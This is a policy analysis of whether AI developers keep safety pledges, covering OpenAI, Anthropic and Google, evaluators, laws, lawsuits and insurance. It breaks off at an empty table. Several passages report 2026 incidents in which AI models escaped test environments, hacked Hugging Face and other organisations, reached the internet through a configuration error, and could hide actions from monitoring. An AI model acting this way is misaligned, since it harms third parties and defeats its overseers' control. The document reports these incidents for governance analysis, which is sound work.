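OpenAI disbanded the team led by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever in May 2024. About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that the company never fulfilled its promise of computing power and that its leaders repeatedly turned down requests for chips. When Leike resigned, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", according to another Fortune article (2024). OpenAI did not immediately respond when Quartz asked about the computing power.

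OpenAI has a partial defence because its promise was vague. One of Fortune's sources said the company had never made clear whether it meant 20% a year for four years or 5% a year for four years. If OpenAI had secured enough chips by July 2023 to supply 100 units of computing a year, the first reading would have entitled the team to about 17 units in the ten months before it was disbanded, and the second to about 4.

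The team's share also depends on OpenAI's total computing power. daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent* reports that a New Yorker investigation found the team got only 1–2% of that total. If the company's supply had tripled to 300 units a year, 5 units would be 1.7% of it. The New Yorker's figure could therefore be consistent with the weakest reading of the promise.

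That defence fails after May 2024, when OpenAI disbanded the team ten months into a four-year promise, unless the company gave the rest of the computing power to other people doing the same work. Only OpenAI has the records to show whether it did. Based on the available evidence, OpenAI probably broke the promise, but that evidence comes from unnamed people, some of whom may have had grievances. Although the promise included a number, outsiders could not check whether OpenAI met it because they could not see how the company allocated its chips.

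### Models released before their safety reports

The companies that signed the White House pledge in 2023 promised to publish a report, including safety test results, on each significant new model that the pledge covered. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published a short safety document (a model card) about three weeks later. To publish it on time, Google would have had to finish the document sooner or hold back the model for a few weeks, while rivals were releasing new models every month or so.

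Google said that the release was experimental and that it had already tested the model for safety. Critics replied that the public was using it. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, which Google said it was meeting.

OpenAI had done something similar in February 2025, when it released its research agent, deep research, about three weeks before publishing the safety report. In April it released GPT-4.1 without a separate report, saying it was not a frontier model. This is defensible because the July 2023 version of the White House pledge exempted weaker models. Gemini 2.5 Pro is harder to exclude because Google presented it as its most intelligent model.

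The pledge set no deadline for the reports, so Google could say it kept its promise late. But a report published after release is much less useful, because outsiders cannot object to the tests before people start using the model. The delay suggests that a company can set aside even a modest promise when keeping it would delay a launch.

### OpenAI's clause on rivals

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, allows the company to adjust its safeguard requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also said it would keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

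Without the clause, OpenAI might have had to withhold a profitable model while a less careful company sold a similar one. Critics worry that the clause lets the least careful developer lower the standard for everyone. The conditions reduce that danger, but OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met them.

OpenAI's framework now allows it to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous system first, so its promise to keep them is a weaker predictor of its conduct than before. Suppose there is a 30% chance of such a release, and that OpenAI would then relax its requirements half the time. The original requirements would hold in only 85% of cases, even if OpenAI followed its framework perfectly. The framework requires OpenAI to announce the change, so outsiders should at least learn when it happens.

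### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which set the safeguards required at each level of model capability. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. This was one of the most demanding promises any AI developer had made, since the pause could have lasted years.

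Anthropic kept the policy's less demanding promises. In May 2025 it activated the third level of safeguards, ASL-3, which are mainly meant to stop people with modest resources from using a model to make chemical or biological weapons. They included classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers. The company was often unsure whether a model had passed a threshold, and says it applied the safeguards anyway as a precaution. It also says their cost was reasonable, so this was only a moderate test of its commitment.

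Anthropic dropped the unconditional pause in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026. The table compares the earlier approach with the text of version 3.0.

| | Versions from 2023 to 2025 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| If Anthropic's safeguards are inadequate | Pause development and deployment | No unconditional promise to pause |
| What rivals do | Anthropic promised safeguards whatever they did, but said it might revise the policy if they made no similar commitments | Anthropic promises to stay in line with its stricter recommendations only if it is confident that other relevant developers are doing so |
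| Status of future safeguards | Requirements tied to each level | Plans the company expects to carry out, and public goals that are "not hard commitments" |
| Public reporting | A report on its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 | A report on overall risk every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances |

OpenAI's clause and Anthropic's new policy both make commitments depend on what rivals do, but they differ when a company cannot tell what its rivals are doing. OpenAI's requirements stand unless it finds that a rival has released a dangerous system, so they would still apply. Anthropic is committed to its stricter recommendations only when it is confident that others are following similar ones, so it would not be bound by them.

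Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. The first was that the thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not establish that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial that it supported also produced ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

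The second reason was political. Anthropic had hoped that models reaching a threshold would prompt governments and other companies to act. Governments did begin requiring companies to publish safety frameworks, but the American federal government prioritized competitiveness and growth.

Anthropic's third reason was that it might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone. It cited a report by RAND, a research organisation, on protecting model weights. RAND described its highest level of security, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible". A company that had promised to pause until it reached that level might have had to stop indefinitely. Anthropic said it could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

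These reasons are plausible, and publishing them was better than quietly weakening the definitions. But the third reason was foreseeable, since Anthropic says it knew in 2023 that some later safeguards would probably be difficult or impossible to achieve alone. It hoped governments would help by the time it needed those safeguards, so its original promise to pause committed it to stopping if they didn't. Semafor described the change as easing safety restrictions to avoid slowing development.

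The change was an announced revision, since Anthropic made it before reaching the higher levels. It still counts against the original promise as a forecast, because Anthropic decided before it ever had to pause that it would not accept the full burden of doing so. Anthropic had issued three further revisions by 26 May 2026, so forecasters also need to check which version is in force.

### Would a lone pause make the world safer?

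Anthropic's main argument for the revision is that the danger depends on what all developers do. If a careful company stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

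Suppose three developers each create a 2% chance of a disaster a year, and that these chances can simply be added together. If one developer pauses, the total falls from 6% to 4%. The pause makes the world safer unless it raises the combined risk from the other two by at least 2 percentage points, for example from 2% to 3% each. That could happen if they hired the paused company's staff, or if they had relied on its research.

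The argument that a pause would be self-defeating is stronger if the company that pauses is much more careful than its rivals. For example, if its models create a 0.5% chance of disaster and each rival's models create a 3% chance, an increase of just 0.25 points (a twelfth) in each rival's risk would make the pause self-defeating.

The best reply to the case against pausing alone is that Anthropic's original pledge applied only when it could not make its models safe enough. In that situation, its own contribution to the danger might no longer be small, however careful it had been before. Every developer can also make the same case by pointing to its rivals, and if they all accept it, nobody pauses. This is the free-riding problem again, with a lower risk of disaster as the shared benefit.

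A public pause might also influence others, much as DuPont's offer to give up chlorofluorocarbons informed regulators. An AI company that stopped because it could not control its own model might persuade a government that had ignored its warnings. But Anthropic's experience with ambiguous tests is a reason for doubt, because the company might have only a weak case for stopping when it needed to make one.

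A pause of a few weeks would be unlikely to leave the whole field to less careful companies, but an open-ended one might. Anthropic's argument is therefore a better reason to drop a promise that could require an indefinite halt than to make no firm promise to pause at all. A promise to pause if rivals do the same could solve much of the problem, but only if each company can check whether the others have paused.

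### Pauses in 2026

Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and four other services. OpenAI said it immediately paused work in its research clusters involving frontier models that could execute code. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, on its latest models intended for release.

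Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer while it did smaller tests. OpenAI's later post *Path to Astra* dates the restart to 28 August. The company said the stricter security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure.

The incident was the most obvious reason for the pause, but a written commitment may have contributed. OpenAI had early evidence that Astra, its next model, might reach the Preparedness Framework's "Critical" level for hacking ability. For models at that level, the framework called for safeguards during development as well as before release. It did not specify a two-week pause, so OpenAI had considerable freedom in how to respond.

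Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its safety framework as its models approached the framework's thresholds. A threshold that a company can revise just as a model reaches it is a weak basis for a forecast, whether the revision makes the rules stricter or looser. That is true even though a company may well learn something from an accident that justifies a revision.

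In its report on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI acknowledged that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

A second pause began on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI suspended training of its most capable models and used teams of AI agents to look for weaknesses in its defences. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found flaws that let them escape their test environments and reach the live internet. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws, and it resumed training on 1 October.

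Both of OpenAI's training pauses have ended. The September pause was useful because it exposed flaws the company had not known about, but OpenAI decided for itself when its defences were good enough. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which explains the new defences, appeared on 23 October, three weeks after training resumed. On 22 October, the outside organisations METR and Redwood Research reported further weaknesses from a review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

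Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. Holding back a finished model can lose a company sales and market position, so this may have been the most expensive of OpenAI's decisions. It is unclear whether the Preparedness Framework required the decision.

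Anthropic had incidents too. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes how Claude models got out of cybersecurity tests that were supposed to be sealed off and entered outside organisations' real systems. In a post on 31 August, Anthropic said it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. It took these steps six months after dropping its general promise to pause, so that promise cannot have been the reason.

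These decisions show that AI developers will sometimes stop expensive work, even while competing with one another. They are weaker evidence that a developer will stop because it promised to. A developer whose models have hacked another company risks lawsuits, new laws and more break-ins if it carries on as before, so pausing may also cost less than continuing. The original pledges were meant to make companies stop before any harm had occurred, when they would have less to gain from stopping.

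### Outside evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. The promise had drawbacks for the companies, because the evaluators could see trade secrets and publish embarrassing findings. At the end of that month, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that such schemes might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if companies ignored their findings.

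Anthropic had begun to keep its promise by 15 October. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started giving this access to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams.

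OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as evaluators. The company offered what it called "deep access", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, but each evaluator's access depends on its task.

| | Anthropic's arrangement with METR | OpenAI's first phase |
|---|---|---|
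| Access | Tools and systems broadly comparable to those of internal risk teams | Selected models, data and systems for each assessment |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages employees to share information as they would with colleagues | Apollo may talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance |
| Publishing | METR needs no prior approval, and Anthropic may remove only narrow kinds of information | OpenAI may ask for confidential information to be removed |
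| Position in late November 2026 | Began in October | Agreements signed, with Transluce due on site in early December |

Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to "employee-like" access. Its staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI studying how well the company's tests detect deception and similar behaviour. They will be able to read some models' raw written reasoning, but they may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which are the ones outsiders know least about.

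The terms do include some protections. Transluce is taking no payment and will report which access requests OpenAI refused. Its complete findings will go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. OpenAI and Transluce also intend to arrange a longer assessment with broader access in early 2027.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working at OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to subvert the controls on them. They can publish something they learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so, and readers will at least know that something is missing.

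Critics argue this falls well short of the September promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said only two of the evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Tomek Korbak, a safety employee OpenAI had fired, called the September pledge an "awkward overpromise" that the company was quietly abandoning. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, so he knew the subject well, but he also had a personal dispute with the company.

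OpenAI replied that there were no established standards for this kind of evaluation and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. It also said evaluators could ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators and thinks the programme plausibly satisfies the White House accord that OpenAI signed later in September, but concludes that it does not meet the earlier promise by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. That is the fairest reading of the position in late November. Altman's promise had no deadline, so OpenAI could still keep it.

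Anthropic also gives the other organisations in its programme less access than it gives METR. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three levels of access, with METR alone at the top. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is at the lowest level and needs Anthropic's permission to publish. Anthropic had first named the consulting firm Accenture as an embedded evaluator. It pays Accenture for the work, and the two already run a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators objected to embedded evaluators having other significant business with the companies they assess.

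### How the promises turned out

The table sorts the episodes by what happened. "Restraint" means a company stopped or delayed something though no specific promise clearly required it to.

| Promise or decision | What keeping it would cost, or did cost | What the company did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023: 20% of its secured computing power for superalignment | Chips it could have used for products | Gave the team far less, according to unnamed sources, and disbanded it | Probable breach |
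| Google, 2023: a report on each significant new model | A few weeks' delay to Gemini 2.5 Pro | Published a short report about three weeks after release | Kept late |
| OpenAI, 2023: the safeguards in its framework | Sales lost to a less careful rival | Added an exception for rivals' conduct in April 2025 | Announced revision |
| Anthropic, 2023: ASL-3 safeguards | Engineering work, at a cost it called reasonable | Activated them in May 2025 | Kept |
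| Anthropic, 2023: a pause if safeguards were inadequate | Possibly an indefinite halt | Dropped the promise in February 2026, before reaching the higher levels | Announced revision |
| OpenAI, August 2026: training pause | Two weeks, and longer for its largest run | Resumed after tightening security | Restraint after an incident, partly supported by its framework |
| OpenAI, September 2026: training pause | 11 days | Resumed on 1 October | Restraint after an incident |
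| OpenAI, September 2026: GPT-6.1 Astra | Sales of a new model | Shelved the October release | Restraint after internal tests |
| Anthropic, August 2026: halt to some evaluations and training | Several weeks of higher-risk training | Halted them after its models entered real systems | Restraint after incidents |
| Anthropic, September 2026: employee-like access for evaluators | Exposure of secrets and mistakes | Gave METR access from October | Kept so far |
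| OpenAI, September 2026: employee-like access for evaluators | Exposure of secrets and mistakes | Offered narrower access | Not kept by late November |

The companies kept promises that placed a moderate burden on them, and changed or broke those that would have taken a large share of their computing power or stopped their work for a long time. The older industries have a similar record.

Seven promises are too few to calculate a useful rate. Moving one to a different category would change that category's share by 14 percentage points, and several of the classifications are open to dispute. Some of the promises are also related, since OpenAI promised to admit evaluators in response to Anthropic's promise. The table leaves out companies such as xAI and Meta, which may have behaved differently.

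Most of the facts come from the companies themselves. OpenAI reported why it paused, what it repaired and when it resumed, and Anthropic judged for itself that its ASL-3 safeguards were adequate. The main exception is the superalignment promise, where the evidence comes from anonymous insiders. That may be one reason it looks worse than the others, since outsiders usually learn that a company has broken an internal promise only if somebody leaves or talks.

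Many decisions never become public. Pledges would look less reliable than they are if a company canceled a dangerous experiment because of its framework and said nothing, and more reliable if it secretly skipped a test it had promised to run. The evaluators now entering the companies could uncover some decisions of both kinds, provided they can see them and publish what they find.

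## What can enforce AI developers' commitments

Outside evaluators can report that an AI developer has broken a promise, but they cannot fine it or make it stop. Some regulators and prosecutors now can, and insurers or a body run by the developers might one day have similar power.

### California's SB 53

California has made safety frameworks binding on the companies that write them. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The law covers companies that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, including their affiliates' revenue. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to $1 billion in property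 damage, in a single incident.

SB 53 does not set a minimum level of safety. Each company chooses the danger thresholds and safeguards in its own framework, and it can change them if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. Anthropic's decision to drop its unconditional pledge to pause would be lawful under this rule, since the company published its reasons. The law penalizes companies for breaching their frameworks, but not for announced revisions. It also gives their lawyers a reason to prefer vague wording, because a promise only to "consider" a safeguard is hard to break.

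The rules on publication are stricter. A large developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results no later than the day it deploys a new model. A delay like Google's with the Gemini 2.5 Pro report would now be legally risky. The law exempts releases made mainly so that outsiders can help develop or evaluate a model. A company might argue that this exemption covers an "experimental" release, but that would be hard to argue if the general public was using the model.

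Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, but the definition is narrow and mostly covers incidents that kill or injure people or cause catastrophic damage. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 might qualify only under a clause about models that deceive their developer to get around its controls. That clause also requires that the deception materially increase catastrophic risk and happen outside a test designed to provoke it.

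The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, legislators cut the maximum from $10 million and exempted false statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith. A company just large enough for the law to apply has about $500 million in annual revenue. If following its framework delayed a product and cost it 1% of that revenue, it would lose $5 million, five times the maximum fine for one violation. A court might find several violations in one episode, since the law does not define how to count them, but the fine alone is unlikely to make a company keep an expensive promise.

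SB 53 may do more to help outsiders learn of broken promises. It forbids developers to retaliate against safety staff who report serious dangers or violations to the Attorney General, and it requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel. The evidence about OpenAI's superalignment team came from unnamed insiders who had no such law to protect them. But the protection covers only employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents, and legislators removed contractors from it.

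*OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) describes an early complaint under the law. In September 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released its Astra models without publishing risk assessments it had committed to, including one on loss of control. A missing document is the easiest kind of violation for outsiders to spot, but they would find it much harder to tell whether a company had followed its framework during an internal test. The Midas Project also cannot take the matter to court itself.

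### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It resembles California's law but gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident, and it allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. California only requires a company to describe its approach to using outside assessors, so a company could comply by saying that it rarely uses them.

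The European Union combines a voluntary code with a binding law. Its AI Act requires companies that make the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and a Code of Practice published in July 2025 describes one way to do this. A company that signs the code can more easily show that it complies with the Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

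Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose AI models under the EU AI Act. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of €20 billion, that is €600 million, which is large enough to affect a decision about a product launch. The Commission can also require a company to restrict or withdraw a model in the EU. The Act applies whether or not a company has signed the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, so Meta's refusal to sign is weak evidence that it will take fewer precautions than the companies that signed.

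### When a broken promise is deception

American consumer protection law can cover a safety promise even if no AI law does. Under the Federal Trade Commission's (FTC's) 1983 policy statement, a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The FTC does not have to prove that the company intended to deceive anyone or that the promise created a special duty to the public. A court found that the Frank Statement had not created such a duty.

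Breaking a promise is not automatically deceptive. A company that says it monitors all its tests around the clock when it does not is making a false statement. If it instead says it plans to use a fifth of its computing power for safety and later changes its mind, the FTC would have a harder case, unless the company never had such a plan or kept advertising it after dropping it. The FTC would also have to show that the promise mattered to customers, and someone who uses a chatbot to plan meals may not care how much computing power safety researchers get. Careful wording reduces the legal risk further. Anthropic now describes some of its safety goals as "not hard commitments", which makes them harder to challenge as deceptive but also less useful for predicting what it will do.

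The FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*, in The Indian Express, cites a person familiar with the inquiry who said that it would examine whether AI companies had engaged in unfair or deceptive practices, and that its early steps came before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. The agency confirmed the investigation on 30 September but did not say whether it had found any violation, according to Keith (2026) in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*.

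In October the FTC subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents on security incidents and safeguards, and for some of their marketing materials, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. The request for marketing materials suggests investigators want to compare what the companies told customers with what they did.

A first deception case usually ends with an order about future conduct rather than a large fine, but violating that order can be very expensive. In 2019, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion over charges that it had violated a 2012 FTC order on privacy.

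### The states' lawsuits

State attorneys general moved faster than the FTC. On 14 October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI for allegedly misleading consumers about ChatGPT's safety, especially for children (Mint, *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?*, 2026). A month later, California became the first state to sue over the cyberattacks (Reuters, *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*).

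California's case depends partly on showing that OpenAI's conduct did not match its public statements. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public it ran its experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight. It also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped the test environment, and that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. If the state can prove this, it will have shown a false statement about what the company was already doing, which is the easier kind of deception case.

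The complaint's title page cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance rather than SB 53. An unfair competition claim can rest on a violation of another law, so the state could still invoke SB 53. The older laws also offer stronger remedies. The state wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the allegedly risky ones, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Those profits could far exceed $1 million.

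OpenAI disputes the state's allegations. Its spokesman told the Associated Press that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports on the incident and strengthened its safeguards. The Attorney General's office replied, in effect, that OpenAI had not answered its detailed questions, so nobody outside the company knew the extent of the problem, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). A court can order a company to hand over records, as the tobacco cases showed, but the smokers who had relied on the Frank Statement waited decades for them.

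California also has a financial interest in the industry's success. The Los Angeles Times cites an August report that the state attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it for OpenAI and Anthropic, and that this investment helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. This might make the state reluctant to impose a penalty that would drive either company away, although it did not stop the Attorney General from suing.

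### The Frontier Model Forum and the White House accord

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023 to support safety research, develop good practices and share information. Amazon and Meta joined later. The founders did not give it inspectors or the power to fine members. It could spread knowledge, as institutional theorists expect trade associations to do, but a member that ignores its advice risks little beyond embarrassment.

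The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives from six companies signed on 29 September 2026, has more ambitious aims. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Amazon and Microsoft, which both signed the 2023 White House pledge, are not among them. Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord* describes four layers of control in the one-page document:

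- Internal controls to monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release.
- An internal team to check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess the same controls.
- An independent committee of the board to review both sets of findings and make sure the company acts on them.

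The accord is voluntary, contains no penalties and names no federal agency to supervise it. Trump called it "morally binding". Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that the administration has repeatedly rejected sweeping federal legislation in favour of what Trump called "tremendous self-policing". The companies may therefore have signed partly to pre-empt a law, although some of their executives have called for one. If so, they have not entirely succeeded, since in November members of Congress were still debating a bill that would require independent security audits.

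Mondaq calls outside auditing the accord's most interesting feature and notes that banks and public companies already rely on it. The comparison is useful, but financial auditors can check a company's books against detailed accounting rules, while the accord has no technical standard for auditors to apply. Under the accord, auditors are asked to assess whether a company's controls work as intended. They could do this by trying to defeat the controls or by reviewing management systems, but such reviews brought no detectable benefit in Responsible Care.

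The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the White House announced them after the companies met administration officials, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| Form an internal team and hire an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce a process for putting internal controls in place | 31 December 2026 |
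| Have minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| "Aim to" have an independent board committee review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

These dates make the accord much easier to check, because a company either will or won't have hired an auditor by the end of the year. The auditor's independence will be harder to judge, because each company chooses its own auditor and presumably pays them, as the factories in Gujarat did.

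The government may also tighten or abandon its approach. Its task force, the Super Intelligence Force, is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days of its announcement on 4 October, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson is one of its vice chairs, and Baker Botts says the task force will consider how existing liability laws could apply to AI companies.

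### When insurers reduce risk

An insurer that has to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them. It can inspect its customers, charge careless ones more or refuse to cover them. But insurance can also make a company less careful. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh this moral hazard. Insurers have sometimes enforced safety codes and paid for safety research. They have also underpriced risks to win customers, and encouraged companies to treat compliance as a formality or hide information that could be used against them in court.

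Insurance could help most where a company would otherwise escape much of the cost of an accident. Suppose a developer with $10 billion in assets could cause a disaster costing $100 billion, and a precaution costing $50 million a year would cut the yearly chance of that disaster by 0.1 percentage points. The precaution would save society an average of $100 million a year. But the company cannot lose more than its $10 billion, so it would save an average of only $10 million a year and has no financial reason to pay for the precaution. An insurer liable for the full $100 billion would save the full $100 million a year, so it could require the precaution or offer a discount large enough to pay for it.

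The company has little reason to buy that insurance, because it would pay to cover losses that would otherwise fall on other people. If it bought a cheap policy covering only its own $10 billion, from an insurer that never inspected it, it would lose even its $10 million incentive to be careful. Trout therefore recommends legally requiring developers to insure against catastrophic risks, ideally through a single specialised insurer or a mutual owned jointly by the developers. He would not let a company meet the requirement through an insurer it alone owns.

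He expects less from insurance against small accidents and faulty products. Customers can punish a company whose chatbot gives them bad advice, and ordinary lawsuits can cover the damage. But if an AI agent attacks the computer system of someone who was never a customer, that person cannot respond by switching to a rival.

The insurance market is not moving towards Trout's proposal by itself. Insurers typically exclude the catastrophic risks that he considers most important. Since January 2026, they have also been able to use standard clauses from Verisk, which drafts policy wording for American insurers, to exclude injury and damage caused by generative AI from general business policies. Exclusions reduce moral hazard because companies bear more of the cost themselves, but they also remove the insurer's reason to inspect those companies.

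Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in AI insurance, although he says it did not fund the research. His proposal would also be hard to put into practice because there is no history of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a premium. A single insurer would be under less pressure to undercut rivals, but it could still misjudge the risk. An AI mutual would probably need its own inspectors or an organization like INPO to carry out inspections.

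### An INPO for AI

In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) examine whether AI developers could borrow from aviation and nuclear power. They draw four lessons from each industry, using regulatory documents, incident statistics, case histories and expert assessments. From these lessons they derive five recommendations for industry consortia, including the Frontier Model Forum, and two for national regulators. They argue that voluntary initiatives can use companies' expertise and resources to help reduce new risks without burdening the companies excessively.

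The strongest argument for such a body is expertise. Few people outside the leading developers have trained a frontier model, much as few people outside the utilities had run a large reactor. Engineers on loan from other developers might notice a badly isolated test environment sooner than a government inspector would. Simpson and colleagues also include recommendations for regulators, recognising that an industry body should not have to work alone. Peach Bottom supports this view.

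Trade secrets are a bigger obstacle than they were for nuclear power, because an engineer inspecting a rival AI company might learn how to build a better model. An institute could avoid this by using only permanent staff and independent evaluators, but it would lose some of the current expertise that made INPO's borrowed inspectors useful.

### Do AI developers lose together?

INPO's members believed that an accident at any plant would hurt them all. The incidents of 2026 offer some evidence of whether the same is true in AI.

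Governments responded to the whole industry. The FTC's inquiry covers several companies. A bipartisan group of attorneys general asked Congress to regulate large AI developers after incidents at several laboratories (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). California Attorney General Rob Bonta said his office was "looking very closely" at OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng, *Rob Bonta*, 2026).

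But this is not a clean test of shared reputation, because Anthropic's models had also entered real organisations' systems, and officials may have been investigating each company for its own failures. The FTC had also taken its first steps before the Hugging Face attack became public. Better evidence would come from an incident at one company that led to demands on developers with clean records, or from a share-price study like Barnett and King's.

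California and the eight other states, however, sued only OpenAI. OpenAI complained that California had singled it out for a problem every major laboratory had found. The company has an interest in spreading the blame, but it was bearing legal costs that its rivals were not.

Competition could make one developer's failure profitable for the others. Suppose an incident costs each of five developers 2 in lost public trust, and customers worth 15 leave the developer responsible and split equally among its four rivals. Each rival loses 2 but gains 3.75, for a net gain of 1.75. A nuclear utility in another region would suffer the loss without gaining any customers. If the incident were serious enough to cost each AI developer 20, the rivals would still gain only 3.75 each from new customers. AI developers therefore have more reason to cooperate to prevent a catastrophe than to prevent the smaller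 failures that might give warning of one.

Trout sees the same conflict among AI developers, who are racing for market share but whose reputations would all suffer from an AI equivalent of Three Mile Island. After that accident, the nuclear companies gave an institute the right to inspect them, whereas the AI incidents so far have led to investigations, lawsuits and a one-page accord.

New entrants weaken the analogy further. A utility needed a large plant and a licence to run a reactor, and INPO eventually included every American utility with a reactor. An AI institute could include all six signatories of the accord and still have no influence over DeepSeek or Alibaba. Start-ups would have the same reason as the new reactor firms to stay outside. Governments or large customers could make membership a condition of access to their markets, but the accord includes no such request.

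### The six features applied to AI

The table codes AI developers as a group, using the same rules as the historical comparison. A question mark again means that a reasonable person could choose a different answer.

| Feature | Pledges of 2023 and 2024 | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
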